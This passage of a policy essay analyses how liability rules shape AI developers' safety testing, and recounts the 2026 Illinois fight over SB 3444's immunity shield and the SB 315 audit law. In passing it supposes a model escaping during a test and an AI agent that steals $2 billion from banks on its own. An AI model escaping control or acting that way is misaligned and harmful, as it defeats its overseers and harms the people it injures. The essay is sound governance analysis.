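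Suppose that without a test, victims would win one time in five. With the test records, they would win half the time, and courts would double the award because the company had released a model it knew to be dangerous. The company then expects to pay $20 million if it doesn't test and $55 million if it does. It could also run a sham test for $1 million, designed to find nothing, which would leave both the danger and the victims' chances unchanged. If nobody can tell a sham test from an honest one, the company faces these expected costs:

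| Rule | No test | Sham test | Honest test | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | $20 million | $21 million | $55 million | No test |
| Full shield for developers that test | $20 million | $1 million | $5 million | Sham test |
| Triple damages for developers that don't test | $60 million | $21 million | $55 million | Sham test |
| Duty to test, with an expected fine of $40 million | $60 million | $21 million | $55 million | Sham test |
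| Victims can't use the test records | $20 million | $21 million | $15 million | Honest test |

The result under present law depends heavily on how much the records help victims. If courts did not double the award, the company would run an honest test unless its records raised victims' chances of winning above 30%. It would also test if victims of an untested model won more than 55% of the time. Courts could therefore solve much of the problem by treating a failure to test as strong evidence of carelessness.

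The legal shield, the extra damages and the duty to test all get the company to run some test, but they leave it with a reason to run a bad one. If an independent evaluator runs the test, the company can no longer choose a sham test, and an honest one becomes its cheapest option under all three. Who runs the test therefore matters at least as much as which remedy the law uses.

The remedies also leave victims with different claims. A full shield would leave them with none, although under Ball's version the company would probably lose its protection if it learned that the model was dangerous and released it without safeguards, because that looks reckless. Either triple damages or a duty to test would leave ordinary claims in place. Triple damages in this case would come to $30 billion, but the company would pay only if there was an outbreak and victims traced it to the company's model. Under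 a duty, an inspector could act before anyone fell ill, though the fine would again have to be far larger than current state laws allow.

Ramakrishnan thinks a duty is needed for a similar reason. The extra damages he proposes would apply only after a successful lawsuit, and he doubts they could fully cancel the disincentive that any exposure to lawsuits creates. A model by the economists Chen and Hua, published in *The Economic Journal*, partly supports him. They find that making AI companies pay more than the actual harm can benefit society when losses are ordinary, but that regulation can do better when companies must choose how much research to aim at extreme risks.

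There is also too little research into AI's dangers for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability does not solve this problem, because safety research is a public good. A developer that pays to discover a new danger helps its rivals as well as itself. A legal shield would remove one reason not to look for dangers, but it would not compensate the developer for the benefit to others. A duty to test could at least make every large developer do a share of the work.

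But a duty to test can also fail. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The industry followed formal compliance procedures, but serious safety problems persisted. AI developers that must complete a fixed list of tests could behave the same way.

### Keeping test results out of court

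The last row of the table describes a much narrower protection than Ball's. Victims could still sue the company, using any evidence except its test records. In this example, that protection is enough to make an honest test worthwhile for the company. Because the company would still have to pay some victims, it would also have a reason to add safeguards if the test found a danger.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a protection of this kind for cybersecurity. It would keep a company's investigation of a breach out of discovery, whether or not a lawyer was involved, and the company would not lose the protection by sharing the findings with insurers or regulators. They also consider a rule against using the company's response to a breach as evidence of earlier carelessness. American courts already have such a rule for repairs after an accident, so that a shop owner can fix a broken stair without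 appearing to admit fault.

In return, they would make companies disclose more facts. Companies would have to report all severe breaches to the government, and an independent system might automatically preserve computer logs for plaintiffs to use. Victims would lose access to the company's analysis of its mistakes but would have better evidence for their own analysis.

Earlier proposals for a cybersecurity privilege would also have covered tests done before a breach. Schwarcz and colleagues reject this because they found little sign in their interviews that fear of lawsuits was preventing such tests, and because secrecy would make it harder to hold careless companies responsible. An AI privilege based on their reasoning would protect an investigation into how a model escaped during a test, but not the biologists' test of whether a model can help with pathogens.

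It seems sensible to start by protecting investigations after an incident, because the evidence of harm from missing records is strongest there. The case for protecting tests before release is more speculative. It would be stronger for unusual, exploratory tests than for standard ones, which developers have good reason to run anyway.

A protection for AI test records would also have to cover results that help the developer. OpenAI cites favorable test results in its defense against the Raines, and it would be unfair to let a developer do this while keeping unfavorable results out of court. California's SB 813 instead allows results into court, where a certifier's audit can help either side.

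Keeping records out of court would probably hurt victims' cases less in AI than in many other fields, because a model can often be tested again. If the developer has kept the version that caused the harm, a court could let the victims' expert examine it. The victims would need to find an expert, and the examination would show what the model can do but not what the company knew when it released the model.

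### Evaluators who need an invitation

Experts willing to testify for victims may be hard to find. Ramakrishnan points out that former frontier lab employees founded many of the leading organizations that test models for dangerous abilities, and make up much of their staff. These organizations also depend on the labs for access to models. An evaluator that testifies for a victim or publishes a harsh report might not get access to the next model.

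This makes outside evaluators less likely to be as honest as the pathogen example requires. If a developer must hire an independent evaluator to avoid extra damages, it can choose one that has been easy to work with. Ball's certifiers would face the same pressure. A legislature could reduce that pressure by giving approved evaluators a legal right of access, so that a developer could not shut one out for finding a problem. The SAFE AI Act would do this most directly, by placing government evaluators inside the companies. But legal access would not remove evaluators' financial and personal ties to the labs.

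A mandate can also discourage testing, depending on how it defines whom it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer different remedies, but shortly after Ball published his plan for a shield, they jointly warned in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) against a law that applies only to models with known dangerous properties. A developer could avoid such a law by not finding out whether its model had those properties. In the pathogen case, a positive test would both bring the company under regulation and create evidence for victims.

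They would instead have the law cover companies based on their size. Their sample text applies to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI, whatever its tests find. A covered company might have to disclose regularly whether it has found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models, including those still in training, and how it looked for them. It might also have to report major decisions between these disclosures, or hire independent auditors before making especially risky ones. The paper offers these duties as possibilities without endorsing them.

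Regular reports would avoid some arguments about which updates count as new models. They would also make it riskier for a developer to stay silent, because it would have to describe its search even when it had found nothing. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this because there are so few frontier developers that the split would be obvious. They have no good answer for dangerous models from smaller companies.

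Basing coverage on company size would remove only part of the disincentive to look for dangers. All three leading proposals in Congress would let the government block a dangerous model, so a developer that chose its own tests would still have a reason to avoid the one most likely to keep its product off the market. If a model could help make a pathogen, the delay might cost the company far more than the $35 million that honest testing adds to its expected costs under present law. Keeping the results from victims' lawyers would not remove this reason to avoid the test. An evaluator with its own right of access could run the test even if the company didn't want it run.

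## The 2026 dispute in Illinois over a shield for published safety reports

In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, under which a frontier developer could earn immunity by publishing its own safety plan and its own summary of its test results. The bill required no outside evaluator. OpenAI testified for it and Anthropic opposed it. Within about a month, OpenAI had disavowed the immunity shield, and both companies were backing a different Illinois bill that required outside audits.

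### The largest harms, and only those

Under SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer that met the publication conditions "shall not be held liable for critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm counted only if the model helped someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or if the model, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

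SB 3444 reverses Ball's idea of a damage threshold. He suggested a full shield for smaller incidents and a weaker one, or none, for the largest. The bill would have left ordinary law in place for smaller incidents and removed it for the largest. The two plans also cover different conduct, as shown by the following examples, in which the developer was careless but not reckless or grossly negligent.

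| What happens | Ball's shield with a $500 million limit | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses the model to attack one hospital, injuring a patient | No claim | Ordinary claim |
| Criminals use the model to write malicious software, then direct attacks that do $2 billion in damage | Claim, perhaps against a presumption of care | Ordinary claim |
| Terrorists use the model to start an outbreak that kills 5,000 people | Claim, perhaps against a presumption of care | No claim |
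| An AI agent, acting on its own, steals $2 billion from banks | Ordinary claim, because nobody misused the model | No claim |

Rhode Island's strict-liability bill would have made the developer pay for harm like that in the last row. The Illinois bill would have shielded even a careless developer from liability if the damage was large enough.

A cutoff like this produces strange results near the threshold. Suppose terrorists use a model to make a toxin, and each death or serious injury is worth $10 million in damages. A careless developer could owe $990 million if there were 99 victims but would owe nothing if there were 100. If 95 victims were known, the developer would have a reason to look for evidence of five more, and the victims' lawyers would have a reason to argue that there were fewer.

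Unlike Ball's plan, the Illinois immunity clause didn't distinguish between kinds of liability, so a court might have read it to block claims by the state as well as by victims.

### Publication in place of an outside test

To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as the developer's tests, the results that would count as dangerous, and its safeguards. It also had to state whether and how the developer would use outside testers, but a developer could meet this requirement by stating that it would not use them. On release, the developer also had to publish a summary of its test results and what it had done about the risks.

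Nobody would have judged the quality of the tests. The developer could have redacted trade secrets and other proprietary information without the written justification that Lummis's RISE Act would require. It would not have had to publish anything new for a model if it foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. Because the duty to follow the protocol applied before release, a developer that promised to monitor its customers and later stopped might have kept its immunity, unless stopping was reckless.

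The bill did offer a route to outside testing. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements for frontier models, or by signing an agreement that let a federal agency examine its models and release information about its evaluations of public ones. Such an agreement could have given the public much more information than a company's own summary. But a developer could get the same immunity by publishing its own documents instead.

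The weakest part of the trade was that California's SB 53, in force since January, already required the largest developers to do most of what SB 3444 required for immunity. SB 3444 also treated compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework as compliance with its own terms. If a court had found California's law similar enough, a company that obeyed it could have claimed immunity in Illinois without any additional testing or publishing.

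### What OpenAI wanted from it

OpenAI's support became widely known in April. *It’s just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces a WIRED report that described this support as a change of strategy, because the company had mostly opposed bills that could make AI labs liable. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses.

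OpenAI's main argument for SB 3444 was that it would help make rules uniform. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for OpenAI, later said the company had supported the bill because it "helped establish a pathway toward harmonization with emerging national standards." That fairly describes part of the bill. A developer could have used its European, federal or Californian safety work to comply in Illinois, and the act would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. Companies that don't have to prepare several versions of the same safety plan can spend the time saved on safety.

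A better argument for the shield is that developers can't pay for the worst catastrophes anyway, so legislators would lose relatively little deterrence by giving up the threat of lawsuits over them. In return, they could get information that outside researchers and officials could use before anything went wrong. The developer would still be liable if it knew of a serious danger and ignored it.

But the argument works only if the publication is new and the lost deterrence is small. Most of the publication was not new, and the deterrence may not be small for developers worth more than $1 trillion. In the earlier epidemic example, owners with $1.5 trillion at stake spent $1 billion on a test that saved them $3.75 billion a year in expected losses. SB 3444 would have removed the part of those losses that came from liability. If that part was more than about 73%, the test would have cost the owners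 more than it saved them, and the shield would have caused them to drop it. A court might call it reckless to skip such a test, but a developer whose published protocol never mentioned the test could argue that it had done everything the law required.

The $100 billion developer in that example skipped the test anyway, so the bill would only have stopped its victims from collecting whatever assets the company had.

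Uniform rules do not require immunity either. The provisions on European, federal and Californian compliance could have gone into a bill that required developers to publish their plans but did not restrict lawsuits.

### The case against

Anthropic publicly opposed the bill in mid-April. Munis reports that Cesar Fernandez, the company's head of state and local government relations, told Fortune that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." His description is accurate for a catastrophe caused by ordinary carelessness, but "all liability" is an exaggeration because the shield did not cover smaller harms or reckless conduct.

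Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261. It would have required developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, and set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. Developers would also have been liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic was therefore backing more liability for harm to children while opposing a reduction in liability for another kind of harm. It probably had less to fear from the children's provision than OpenAI, which the Raines and other families were already suing.

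A finding in SB 3261, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, is also a good argument against SB 3444. According to the finding, the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but reporting had to become mandatory because not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. If that is right, SB 3444 would have given the most valuable legal protection in exchange for a practice that was already common, and a developer that preferred secrecy could still have declined to publish.

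The Secure AI Project also supported SB 3261. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, told WIRED that there was no reason to reduce AI companies' liability and that SB 3444 had only a slim chance of passing. He cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll is strong evidence that a shield would be unpopular, but weaker evidence about SB 3444, because people might answer differently if they heard the conditions for the exemption. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time," according to Transformer.

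Legal scholars objected most to the standard of fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a defendant's state of mind typically doesn't matter for highly dangerous activities, and that it would be very hard to prove that a company had done something intentionally with AI. The difficulty of proving intent matters less because victims could have shown recklessness instead. But recklessness usually depends on what a company knew, so developers would still have had a reason to avoid finding out about risks. A company that ran weak tests and honestly published the reassuring results would have been well protected. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" and thought the law should be moving in the opposite direction.

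### OpenAI changes sides

In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." According to the testimony, OpenAI had been silent about that provision when it spoke in favor of the bill, and some people had mistaken this for an endorsement.

This explanation is hard to accept. SB 3444 required publication only as a condition of immunity, so a developer that didn't want immunity could have ignored almost the whole act. Without the immunity, the bill would have contained little for OpenAI to support. Transformer also reports that the bill's sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI." The company may have cared mainly about harmonization and underestimated how much attention the immunity would attract, but it can hardly have considered the immunity a side issue.

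OpenAI also endorsed the audit bill, SB 315, and so did Anthropic. Transformer reported that this appeared to be the first time OpenAI had backed third-party audits in a state bill, and Wisor called the two companies' support "a very positive change."

How much OpenAI conceded depends partly on where SB 315 came from. Transformer traces it to SB 3261, the bill Anthropic had supported in April. But SB 315 shares its title, the AI Safety Measures Act, with another Senate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, so legislators may have drawn on both. Either way, the final law doesn't give families a new right to sue over harm to children. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes it as focused narrowly on the most severe harms. OpenAI therefore accepted audits but not the added liability in SB 3261.

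SB 3444 stalled without a recorded vote. The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times and then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the official history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). SB 3312 went back the same day, so the move was a routine end-of-spring step for stalled bills, not a formal rejection of the shield. A July record from BillTrack50 (2026) shows no further action.

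SB 315 passed the House 110–0 a few days later. Rewind 93.5 reports that Fernandez welcomed its "enforceable accountability" and that both companies supported the bill throughout. MultiState instead reports that a key voice in the debate suddenly changed position. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI supported SB 3444 in the spring, then supported SB 315 from the time it began to advance late in the session.

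OpenAI praised SB 315 after Governor Pritzker signed it. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, wrote in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI* that the state would no longer have to rely on companies' own assertions that they had complied. SB 3444 would have had the state rely on those assertions. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) listed independent audits among the core elements that other states should copy.

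Lehane also wrote that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced models, and that policy should shift toward preventing harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward." Van der Merwe and colleagues hold a similar position. Lehane's position leaves room for lawsuits but gives them a smaller role, and it does not commit OpenAI to opposing a shield if Congress attached one to federal testing.

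### What the companies' positions are worth

The dispute is good evidence that the industry had no common view of the trade, as was also the case with SB 813. Two leading developers disagreed in public about immunity for catastrophes, although both would have received it. They then agreed on compulsory audits, but the trade groups did not. The day before the House vote, NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) objected that no recognized standards or certified auditors existed for frontier safety audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes a "fierce tech lobby" against the bill that didn't include Anthropic or OpenAI.

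It is much harder to learn what either company would accept if the choice were its own, because their public positions are also lobbying tactics. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes Lehane's campaign for matching state laws as a backup plan after the industry's push for a friendly federal law stalled in Washington. A company with that aim has reason to support whichever acceptable bill is likely to pass. By May, SB 3444 was making no progress and SB 315 was gaining support. OpenAI's behavior doesn't show whether it endorsed the audits because it had come to think them useful or because an audit of compliance with its own plan was a small concession in exchange for uniform rules.

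Anthropic deserves a little more credit for its opposition, because it spoke against a protection it would have enjoyed. But the sacrifice was small if, as Wisor thought, the bill was unlikely to pass, and the statement also helped Anthropic present itself as the more responsible company. Its record later in the year was mixed. Stanciuc reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" when Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked in October. A company can oppose immunity from lawsuits and still want regulators to have only narrow powers.

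A harder test would be a bill that had a good chance of passing and combined strict outside testing with full liability. SB 315 came closer to this than any other Illinois bill, but it doesn't require outside testing of the model itself.

### Federal bills after Illinois

After SB 3444, the trade that attracted most attention in Congress offered developers a different protection, relief from state regulation, in exchange for accepting federal safety duties. Victims would keep at least some of their claims. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft proposed this trade. Hashim, in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, argued that once SB 315 made audits compulsory in Illinois, a federal bill that offered only transparency in return for blocking state laws was "untenable." The June draft included audits, which was consistent with this argument.

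Relief from state regulation can also shield developers from lawsuits if a legislature writes it broadly enough, because most tort law is state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. If the override covered only statutes like SB 53, the hospital patient could still sue for negligence. If it also covered judge-made law, the patient would depend on the new federal duty, which would help only if private citizens could enforce it. Lawmakers could thus give developers something close to immunity without voting on a clause as conspicuous as the one in SB 3444.

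The Trump administration has spoken against an explicit shield. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). A few days later, he told CNBC that the labs were warning of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking the government to relieve them of liability, and that the administration would not do it (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). His claim that the labs were seeking relief from liability doesn't fit the public positions OpenAI and Anthropic had taken in Illinois by then, though it would have been a reasonable description of SB 3444.

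Bessent used the argument partly to resist a larger role for government. He wanted the labs to take responsibility for themselves and slow down if they thought they should. This is close to Weil's view that liability should be the main check on AI developers, and it is a reason to oppose both the shield and a strict mandate. Some Democrats oppose the shield because they want more liability and more regulation. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on the same day in October, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic risks. The SAFE AI Act, which has a Republican among its three backers, combines liability and regulation in a single draft.
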